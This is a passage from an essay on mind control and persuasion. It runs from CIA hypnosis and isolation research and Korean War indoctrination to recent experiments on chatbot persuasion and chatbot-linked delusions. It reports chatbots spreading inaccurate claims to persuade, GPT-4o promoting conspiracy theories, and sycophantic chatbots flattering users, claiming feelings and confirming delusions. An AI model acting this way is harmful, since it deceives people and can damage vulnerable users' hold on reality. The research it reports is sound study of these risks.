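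The students who expected trouble also signed a form releasing the hospital from legal responsibility. After about an hour they grew restless, and several reported the symptoms that other laboratories had found. One said the walls were starting to waver, and another said the buzz of the light sounded at times like a jackhammer. One pressed the button and gave "disorganization of senses" as a reason. Most of the comparison students alternated between resting and adding numbers, though one was upset enough to leave three minutes before the end.

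Orne and Scheibe also gave both groups ten tests on which earlier researchers had found that isolation made a difference. Of the 14 scores from these tests, 13 differed between the groups in the expected direction. Only six of the differences were statistically significant, by a lenient standard, but the scores taken together left little doubt that the groups differed.

Orne and Scheibe thought that the cues had changed what the students felt, much as a suggestion changes how heavy an arm feels, and that the students were not pretending. They also pointed out that their experiment involved no sensory deprivation, so it could not show how much of the effect in other laboratories was due to deprivation.

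Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Orne noted in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (1969) that volunteers in the early studies typically began to hallucinate about two-thirds of the way through, and that the total length of the session mattered relatively little. Goggles and silence alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but expecting something to happen before the end might. In another experiment, people were told either that visual sensations were normal in the dark or that psychiatric patients had them, and then spent ten minutes in the dark. Those told the sensations were normal reported more of them. Myers and colleagues found that controls who spent a short time in darkness reported visions as often, and as vividly, as men who had been there for days.

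Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes a study in which volunteers, each given a panic button, reported hallucinations and paranoid thoughts after a short stay in a deprivation chamber. Perceptual distortions were much stronger in those who already tended to hallucinate in daily life.

Attitudes to isolation have since reversed. Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991) wrote in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* that restricted stimulation was widely regarded as beneficial. People now pay to relax by floating in dark water tanks, while in the 1950s few volunteers could stand a water tank for more than three hours.

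### Psychic driving

Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist who also worked in Montreal, went much further than Hebb and used patients who had come to him for treatment. In a method he called psychic driving, he played them recorded messages over and over for days at a time. He paired it with "depatterning", using drugs and repeated electric shocks to break down their habits of thought before trying to build new ones.

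The *Montreal experiments* article on Kris Yotam's wiki quotes a research plan to try psychic driving on patients under hypnosis, in continuous sleep, and after isolation using Hebb's techniques had lowered their resistance. The CIA gave Cameron about $84,820 between 1957 and 1962. The agency destroyed its files on the programme in 1973, so nobody knows exactly what each grant paid for.

Cameron had more control over his patients' surroundings than any advertiser or chatbot could have, and he could repeat a message far more often than Hassan and Barber, who stopped at 27 exposures. His treatment could badly damage a patient's mind, but there is no good evidence that the tapes gave patients the attitudes he intended. Former patients described severe and lasting memory loss, and Canada's government later compensated some of them. The shocks and drugs could account for the memory loss without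 the tapes.

### The CIA's search for control

The CIA had begun looking for methods of control well before Dulles's speech. Bunk's *CIA Behavior Control Experiments Focus of New Scholarly Collection* reports that the agency's director approved a plan in 1950 for interrogation teams that would use lie detectors, drugs and hypnotism. That October the agency chose 25 North Korean prisoners of war as its first test subjects, according to The Intercept (2026), which cites a book by the journalist John Marks. The aim was to control a person until he would "do our bidding against his will", even if it meant his own death.

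Similar work continued for years under the code names BLUEBIRD, ARTICHOKE and MKULTRA. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group in Washington, has published more than 1,200 records of it. They describe experiments with drugs, hypnosis, isolation and other extreme techniques, often on American citizens who did not know what was being done to them. Paglen counts at least 149 MKULTRA subprojects. About 20,000 documents survived the destruction of the files because the agency had stored them elsewhere.

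Hypnosis appealed to Morse Allen, who ran ARTICHOKE. According to a chapter of Marks's book in the online Schaffer Library, a stage hypnotist boasted to Allen of using hypnosis to get sex, and said he had convinced one woman that he was her husband. Allen was impressed. He asked young secretaries at the agency to stay after work, hypnotised them, and was satisfied with the results. His test had the same weakness as Rowland's rattlesnake experiment, because the secretaries had good reason to think that a senior colleague would not let them come to harm.

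In 1960 the CIA's own journal published a sceptical article by Deshere, *Hypnosis in Interrogation*. Deshere had searched the professional literature and asked experts from several countries, and found nobody who said they had used hypnosis to question a prisoner. He also gave reasons for doubting that it would work. He may not have known about ARTICHOKE, so the article does not assess everything the agency had tried. But if the agency had had a dependable method, it would have had little reason to tell its own officers that hypnosis probably would not work.

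Paglen takes the opposite view. He writes that the CIA asked whether it could program a mind or bypass a person's judgement, and that the answer turned out to be "yes". Much of his support comes from research in which scientists used electrodes in the brain to steer animals and make people's hands flex. This did control movement, but it required surgery. His other main example is ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. Some users wrongly thought it was conscious, but that is very different from obeying it.

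Biderman and Zimmer asked specialists whether science could be used to force information out of a prisoner determined to keep it. In their introduction they doubted that scientific tests could settle whether everyone has a breaking point, because one can always imagine a stronger pressure or a stronger motive to resist. They noted that people under interrogation had apparently answered a convincing death threat with "go ahead and shoot", then given up the information later under pressure that seemed mild. An interrogator may therefore succeed without being able to predict when or how.

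### What captors achieved in Korea and China

American officials were alarmed by what their captured soldiers had said and signed. Suedfeld, reviewing the research of the 1950s, argued that much of the confusion came from treating three things as one:

1. Small acts of cooperation, such as signing a peace petition.
2. Sustained help, such as writing and broadcasting propaganda or leading discussions against Western policy.
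3. Changed beliefs, which show when someone goes on supporting the captors' cause after release or refuses to go home.

Paglen writes that more than half of the American prisoners had signed statements against the war, although his essay misnames the CIA director of 1973, so his figure should be treated with some caution. Julius Segal reported in 1957 that 15% of the returning prisoners had done things serious enough to justify a court-martial or dishonourable discharge. Of the several thousand Americans who could have returned, 21 refused. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied the returning prisoners, found very few changes that resembled real conversion to Communism. He also thought collaboration had been no more common than among Americans in German and Japanese camps during the Second World War.

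Even refusing to go home is not clear proof that a prisoner's beliefs had changed, because a man who had informed on other prisoners had good reason to fear what would happen to him in America.

The captors' methods were harsh but mostly familiar. Chinese camp staff removed the prisoners' leaders, cut off outside news, and used forged confessions to convince each man that everyone else was cooperating. They falsely named some prisoners as informers, so that the men stopped trusting one another. Food, clothing and medical care depended on good behaviour. Biderman and Zimmer thought writers had made these traditional practices seem more powerful by giving them scientific names.

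Civilians in Chinese prisons faced more intense pressure. Guards and cellmates questioned and accused a prisoner day and night, and sometimes kept him in manacles so that he depended on his cellmates for basic needs. In "struggle" meetings, prisoners who had already confessed pressed the newcomer to do the same. Prisoners applied much of the pressure themselves because they could show their own reform by attacking someone else's lack of it.

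Soviet and East European police relied more on solitary confinement, sometimes for years, interrupted only by interrogation. Alexander Weissberg, whom the Soviet secret police imprisoned in the 1930s, wrote that he preferred even the near-torture he later went through to complete isolation. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956), the standard medical study of these systems, found that the Chinese also isolated important prisoners.

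Schein argued that some people did change because a prisoner needs to make sense of his situation to cope with it. If every source he can reach says he is guilty, the simplest way to make sense of things is to accept it. Words such as "crime" and "freedom" gradually take on the meanings his captors give them. Robert Lifton, a psychiatrist who interviewed people who had been through these prisons and the "revolutionary colleges", also regarded control over communication as the most basic feature of the system.

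That explanation implies that a new belief will weaken when the prisoner can talk to other people again. The evidence comes from case histories, without a proper count of how many prisoners kept their new views or for how long. Some civilian prisoners instead came out determined to spend the rest of their lives fighting Communism.

Captors who want sincere belief also have trouble knowing when they have it. Biderman and Zimmer describe a vicious circle in which threats produce agreement, the captor suspects the agreement is insincere because he used threats, and so he threatens more. They add that people are useful largely because they can take initiative and make choices. An interrogator who destroys that ability gets a less useful person, who could repeat a confession like Dulles's phonograph but could not run a spy ring.

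### Religious recruitment

In the 1970s the argument about brainwashing moved from prison camps to new religious movements, especially the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon had founded in South Korea in 1954. Recruiters invited young people to residential workshops with long lectures and the constant company of friendly members. Some who joined gave up their studies and broke with their families. Their parents often believed the church had brainwashed them, and a few hired "deprogrammers" to seize their adult children and argue them out of their new faith.

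Critics reply that the idea of brainwashing was never sound. The Italian sociologist Introvigne, who has long defended new religions against charges of brainwashing, argues in *Testing Brainwashing Theories* that CIA propaganda invented the idea to explain why intelligent people became Communists. He says the agency then believed its own story and failed when it tried the technique in Canada. He has a point about Canada, but Cameron's failure with drugged patients there is little evidence of what friendship, flattery and a weekend of lectures can do.

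The prison-camp research suggests a better way to settle the dispute. Schein and Segal could judge roughly how often indoctrination worked because they studied prisoners in general, including the large majority who came home unconverted. People who worry about a religious movement usually meet only those who joined. To measure a workshop's influence, researchers have to follow everyone who attends and count how many join and how many are still members some years later. If the workshops could override a person's will, most visitors would join, including those who arrived with firm objections.

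Recruiters also choose whom to invite, and visitors choose whether to come, so even a high rate of joining would not show that the workshop made people join. Unlike prisoners, visitors can usually leave, so those who stay to the end are the ones who liked what they heard on the first day or found it hard to disappoint their new friends.

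## Argument and information in conversation

A political canvasser has a few minutes on the doorstep with someone who did not ask for a visit, while a recruitment workshop has a whole weekend to win over its visitors. Elections are a good place to measure such short attempts at persuasion, because campaigns work from lists of voters and researchers can randomly choose who on the list gets a visit, a phone call or a leaflet.

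### Campaigns and doorsteps

Campaign contact has, on average, almost no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on visits, calls, mail and advertising. Contact within two months of election day changed people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, so a campaign would have to reach about 800 voters to gain one vote. The most optimistic estimate was one vote gained for every 175 voters reached. They then ran nine experiments of their own with an organisation that canvasses door to door, and again found an average effect of about zero.

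Kalla and Broockman's explanation for this is that by the end of a race, voters have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them, and most follow their party. Rival campaigns can't have cancelled each other out, because an opponent has no way of knowing which voters the researchers picked. In votes on specific measures, where no party label appears on the ballot, contact raised support for the campaign's side by about 3 percentage points. It also seemed to work in general elections when campaigns reached people months ahead and measured the effect immediately, but the effect had faded by election day.

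Campaigns can win more votes by testing which voters are open to persuasion. Early in the 2016 race, one organisation ran experiments to see which groups of voters responded, then concentrated on those groups. Scholars Strategy Network's *What campaigns need to know* (2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition.

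Personal conversations about an issue, rather than a candidate, have had larger effects. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, a 2016 experiment by the same two researchers in South Florida, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to use that memory to imagine what transgender people go through. For comparison, other voters had a conversation about recycling. The first conversation took about ten minutes and warmed voters' feelings towards transgender people by about 10 points on a standard survey scale. A difference between the groups remained three months later.

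Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested which part of such conversations mattered by having canvassers talk to voters about unauthorised immigrants. Some canvassers only made arguments, while others made the same arguments but also swapped personal stories with the voter and listened without judging. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding the stories and listening improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. This is a small effect, equal to 2 points on a 0–100 scale if answers had a standard deviation of 25.

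Kalla and Broockman think people resist arguments partly because giving in means admitting a mistake, while a story is harder to argue with. If that were the whole explanation, a chatbot that recites facts should be unpersuasive.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Chatbots that recite facts have been persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat about it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rate it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions, the chatbot moved people by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group.

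Chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 3 percentage points further than reading a 200-word message it wrote. The researchers also compared the effects of several changes to the chatbots.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect, openly available models | 2.3 |
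| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model that has already learned from huge amounts of text. The researchers estimated that this difference mattered more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would. They did not know what OpenAI had changed, so the result shows that post-training matters but not which changes to make.

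Their method of choosing replies resembles the search for adversarial images. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the earlier formula, x was a reply, f(x) was the predicted change in opinion, and S contained only a dozen or so candidates. Even this short search raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 pp to 9 pp, about the same as that of a much larger commercial model. Anyone with modest resources could probably do the same.

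Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving AI models extra data about a person made them little more persuasive. They gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and trained some models on details such as age and party, but no method added more than 1 percentage point. Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its messages to each person, and these results don't rule that out, because even without the extra data a chatbot adapts to its user by answering what they write.

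The models' instructions mattered more. Telling them to copy doorstep conversations in which canvassers swap stories and listen worked less well than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. The chatbots may have done this badly because they have no experiences of their own to share. The doorstep experiments also dealt with prejudice, while these conversations covered hundreds of political issues.

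The most persuasive instruction was to use facts and evidence. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effect between the versions they tested.

The chatbots' accuracy fell as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

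Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehoods persuade better than facts by telling one model to make information up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a chatbot trying to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using worse material.

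### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning in two experiments on 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models released in 2025 by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the first experiment, some participants watched a 30–60 second video in which a human advocate argued for letting illegal immigrants pay state residents' lower college fees. Others talked to a chatbot that argued for the same policy.

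The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault had left the researchers' own video on that subject blank, so they adjusted a result from an earlier study and estimated an advertisement's effect at 5.9 points. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall, and xAI's Grok was the least.

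The second experiment is a better test of resistance, because the chatbots always argued against what the person had said they believed. The four models' average effects ranged from 17 to 26 pp when they argued for the two policies and from 8 to 12 pp when they argued against them. The chatbots may be better at arguing for the policies, or the policies' opponents may have been easier to persuade. A fair number of people had changed position by the end of a conversation in which they typed only about 68 words.

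Chen and colleagues tested the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments, which told models to rely on information, but it did not make them more persuasive overall. It seemed to make Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, a harder test than comparing it with a short video. British volunteers rated one of ten policy statements, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the statement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

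The AI persuaders were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to use information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champion debaters, and most could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 such workers | About 3 hours of live practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
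| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Helped to choose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two further sessions of 4 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Practice made little difference. The canvassers had each held about 10,000 conversations, yet they did no better than the best of the online workers. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their 1.0 pp gain in persuasion could have been due to chance. The 4.1 pp gap comes from the coaching experiment alone, and measured the same way,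 the gap before coaching was 6.0 pp.

The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately and, after allowing for chance, found nobody who was better than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

### Many claims, delivered fast

The debaters wrote 54 words a message on average and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. So in one version of the experiment, the researchers made the AI keep its messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of error of under 2 points either way.

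Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive than people because it can fit more claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. Slowing the AI down also lowered people's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation, and how well the AI had understood them, fell by about half as much.

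This is good evidence that volume matters, but the slowed AI wrote both less and later, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of speed. The number of claims was not randomly assigned either, so it may not be the cause. Even if it is, each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

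Alternatively, long, instant messages may give people no time to think of objections. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans', because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner. It did not, but this is a weak test because the humans' effect was too small to measure properly by the follow-up.

Some other explanations fit the data less well. The AI did not win by keeping people talking, since conversations with the slowed version had almost the same number of turns. It also did not use more intensifying words than the humans to sound more certain. Persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better against the AI than those who relied on facts.

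Chen and colleagues offer a different account, based on an AI's ratings of 4,790 of their conversations for ten strategies. Citing named sources and numbers had no clear link to how much people changed. Urging the person to do something, such as signing a petition, had the strongest link to larger changes, while openly rebutting the person was linked to smaller ones. But a chatbot may start urging action once somebody is already being persuaded, and may argue more with people who resist, so the strategies could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

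The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues' chatbots wrote about ten times as much as the people they talked to, whether or not the chatbots had instructions to use information. A reply can contain many claims without naming sources or giving statistics.

If volume is what counts, some rules of the British contest put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and they also stopped persuaders from typing while waiting for an answer. A real campaign could give its volunteers prepared paragraphs to paste in, which might close part of the gap.

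False claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. People who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the other side had lied (correlation of 0.05). A persuader who leaves out doubtful claims therefore gives up an advantage, and the audience will mostly not notice the difference.

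### From opinions to actions

People give up nothing by moving a slider on a questionnaire, so the researchers also tested whether AI could get them to give away money. They worked with a British fundraising firm whose canvassers had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 of the firm's canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

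Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts rather than from more people giving. The AI used facts about what a donation achieves. The canvassers knew the cause well, but they normally stop people in person, and here they could not use their voices or faces.

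Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults, each about one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

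Across the versions in each experiment, the effect on opinions had almost no relation to the effect on signing. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue moved opinions the most but produced the fewest extra signatures (16.2 percentage points). A strategy that let the AI combine all the others produced the most (23.7 points).

That last result is statistically weak. There were only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, and all the versions in the second experiment increased signing by fairly similar amounts, so a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. A better reason to separate opinions from actions is that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The AI mostly got sympathisers to act, as election campaigns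 do when they get their own supporters to vote, which is quite different from making people act against their wishes.

### What was left months later

Most of the change in opinion was gone within a year. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the contest with human experts, the researchers invited everyone back in September 2026. About two thirds of the people from the opinion experiments (2,782) rated the same statements again, and half of the conversations had taken place at least ten months earlier.

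| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (pp) | Effect at a median of ten months (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4, too small to tell from zero |

If the AI moved someone from 50 to about 63 on the day, that person would be at about 52 ten months later, assuming nothing else had changed their mind. The remaining 1.9 pp is uncertain (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3 pp), and the researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance. Still, it is some evidence that people had changed their minds a little rather than just given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The effect on donations did not last. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

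### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Many people have only mild opinions about public policy. A conspiracy theory can matter much more to its believers, and psychologists have often assumed that counter-evidence doesn't change their minds.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested that assumption in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it with evidence about their particular version. Such Science's *Short dialogues with AI chatbots can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories* quotes the researchers' estimate that belief fell by roughly 20% and had not recovered two months later. A 20% fall takes a rating of 80 to 64, so many people still believed the theory. Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024) reports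 that more than a quarter became unsure after conversations averaging less than 8½ minutes.

People don't seem to change their minds just because the arguments come from a machine. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a later experiment in which the effect did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person.

The same method can make people believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans for a theory they were unsure about and told GPT-4o to argue for or against it. For the first experiment, they removed nearly all the model's safeguards. The model lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 0–100 scale when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.7 when it argued for it. One participant's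 belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99.

The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, and almost as effectively. People also rated the AI's arguments more highly when it was promoting a theory, and trusted AI more afterwards. This may be partly because the AI was agreeing with something they already half believed.

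Very large changes in belief, of 40 points or more, were twice as common when the AI argued against a theory (16% of people) as when it argued for one (8%). After a second conversation that disclosed the deception and corrected the false claims, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information also sharply reduced its ability to promote the theories. But someone using a chatbot to spread a conspiracy theory will not give it that instruction or send a correction afterwards.

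All of these participants had chosen a theory they were unsure about, so the experiment does not show that a chatbot could persuade a firm sceptic.

The evidence on firm believers is less clear. Costello and his co-authors reported in 2024 that belief fell even among people whose theory was important to their identity. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes an analysis of the published conversations in which Brown and colleagues found that resistance was central among the people most invested in a theory. Some of them dismissed the chatbot as naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others did not accept official sources as evidence, which rules out most of what the chatbot can offer.

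Both findings can be true, because the fall reported in 2024 is an average. Costello accepts that talking with a chatbot will not always persuade true believers, according to Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed*.

### Outside the survey

Nearly everyone in the chatbot experiments had agreed to take part in a paid study. They sat at a screen with nothing else to do for ten minutes and rated their opinion as soon as the conversation ended. Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much such a setting can matter. In their survey, one short campaign video raised support for a policy by 13.5 percentage points, but in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, the average effect of campaign contact on votes was close to zero. Part of that gap is due to the subject, since people have firmer views about which party to vote for than about college fees. The rest probably comes from paid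 attention and immediate measurement, which would also increase the measured effect of a chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Outside surveys, the main problem may be getting people to answer. Suppose a party texts 100,000 voters and 2% of them talk to its chatbot to the end. If these 2,000 shift by 13 points that day, and 2 points of that shift remain ten months later, the average shift across the whole list is 0.26 points at first and 0.04 points after ten months. Texting the same people again close to the election could raise these figures, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people just stop replying.

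The persuaders in the experiments were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a doctor or a colleague may have built up years of trust, and text messages between friends can be unusually effective, so a persuader who does better than unknown debaters may not do better than people we know. The stakes were also low. Signing a petition or giving away part of £1 is a much smaller step than changing a vote, refusing a vaccine or handing over savings, and most people had little reason to resist.

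Someone who talks to a chatbot every day becomes familiar with it, and these experiments do not cover people who have used one for months.

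## Long relationships with chatbots and delusional beliefs

Some people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months have come to believe that it was conscious, that they had made a great scientific discovery with its help, or that somebody was watching them. Unlike in the persuasion experiments, where researchers told the chatbot which opinion to argue for, nobody chose these beliefs in advance, and the idea often came from the user.

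### How agreement could feed a delusion

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Delusions often involve persecution, special powers or importance, or being loved by a particular person. Psychosis is a broader condition that can also include hallucinations and disordered thinking. Newspapers often use the term "AI psychosis", but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions" because a delusion is a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

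Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user too much. A chatbot can be sycophantic without endorsing any particular claim. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

Several researchers have proposed that sycophancy feeds delusions through a loop:

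1. The user voices an idea, for example that a series of coincidences at work means that someone is watching them.
2. The chatbot agrees and elaborates, perhaps by adding reasons or treating the coincidences as proof.
3. The user returns more convinced and asks about something stranger.
4. The user spends more time with the chatbot and less with other people, so fewer people are in a position to object.

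*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), compares this to *folie à deux*, in which two people in close contact reinforce a false belief. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the process depends on the user's existing vulnerabilities and pattern of use as well as on the chatbot. The change is usually gradual. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, sometimes after losing sleep and withdrawing from other people. Users who withdraw cut themselves off from outside opinions, as Chinese prison staff did to prisoners by force.

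This loop could make a person more confident in an idea even if they reason sensibly. Suppose a user is 1% sure of an idea and assumes that the chatbot agrees with 80% of true ideas and 40% of false ones. The user should then double the odds that the idea is true each time the chatbot agrees. The odds start at 1 to 99, and after seven agreements they are 128 to 99, a probability of 56%. But if the chatbot agrees with almost everything, those seven replies are almost no evidence that the idea is true. The user has also counted them as seven independent opinions, although they all came from the same system.

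Moore and colleagues cite a 2026 simulation in which sycophancy led even ideally rational users into delusions. This kind of reasoning can explain how someone becomes convinced of a false idea, but not why they keep believing it against strong evidence, which is what makes it a delusion.

### One case

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital in Britain. She had started using a chatbot three months earlier and had exchanged thousands of messages with it. The chatbot told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and the practices of her ancestors, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time she reached hospital, she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. Her parents found the messages only after they took her phone away, so they had no earlier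 chance to correct what the chatbot wrote.

The order of events fits the loop. But the girl had also had cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep for a week, and she had a mild fever when doctors examined her. Illness and lack of sleep can cause similar symptoms, so the case can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

### What people and chatbots wrote to each other

Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and journalists had written about some of them. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many for the researchers to read, so they used a language model to check each message for up to 28 features. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's classifications agreed moderately with the researchers' own (0.57, where 1 is perfect).

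About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot implied that it was conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of its messages, and attributed great importance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. In one reply, it described a user's thought as the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". About half of the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half involved discussions of whether AI is conscious. One person began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a conscious version of a character.

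All 19 users expressed affection for the chatbot as a friend or a romantic partner. One user, who had come to suspect that it had lied, told it that it was "just an AI" and perhaps hadn't known it was lying. The user added that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight" and promised not to do so.

When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became several times more likely to express it too. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. That doesn't show the romance kept people talking, because someone already attached to a chatbot will probably both say so and talk longer. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that emotional dependence on chatbots is correlated with mental health symptoms, but either could cause the other.

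These logs show in detail what such conversations look like, but not how unusual they are. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how often people exchange similar messages with a chatbot without being harmed.

### How common it is

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy that can include delusions. The paper also estimated that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme in California, pointed out that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. On that basis, 0.07% is about 560,000 people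 a week.

That number includes people who would have been unwell even without ChatGPT. It may also include many people who were well, because OpenAI accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases. Suppose 500 users in a million have symptoms. A detector that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else will flag 700 people, or 0.07%, including 300 who have no symptoms.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. This is a share of conversations rather than users, and it is not a count of delusions, because the category includes replies with made-up information as well as replies that confirm a delusion.

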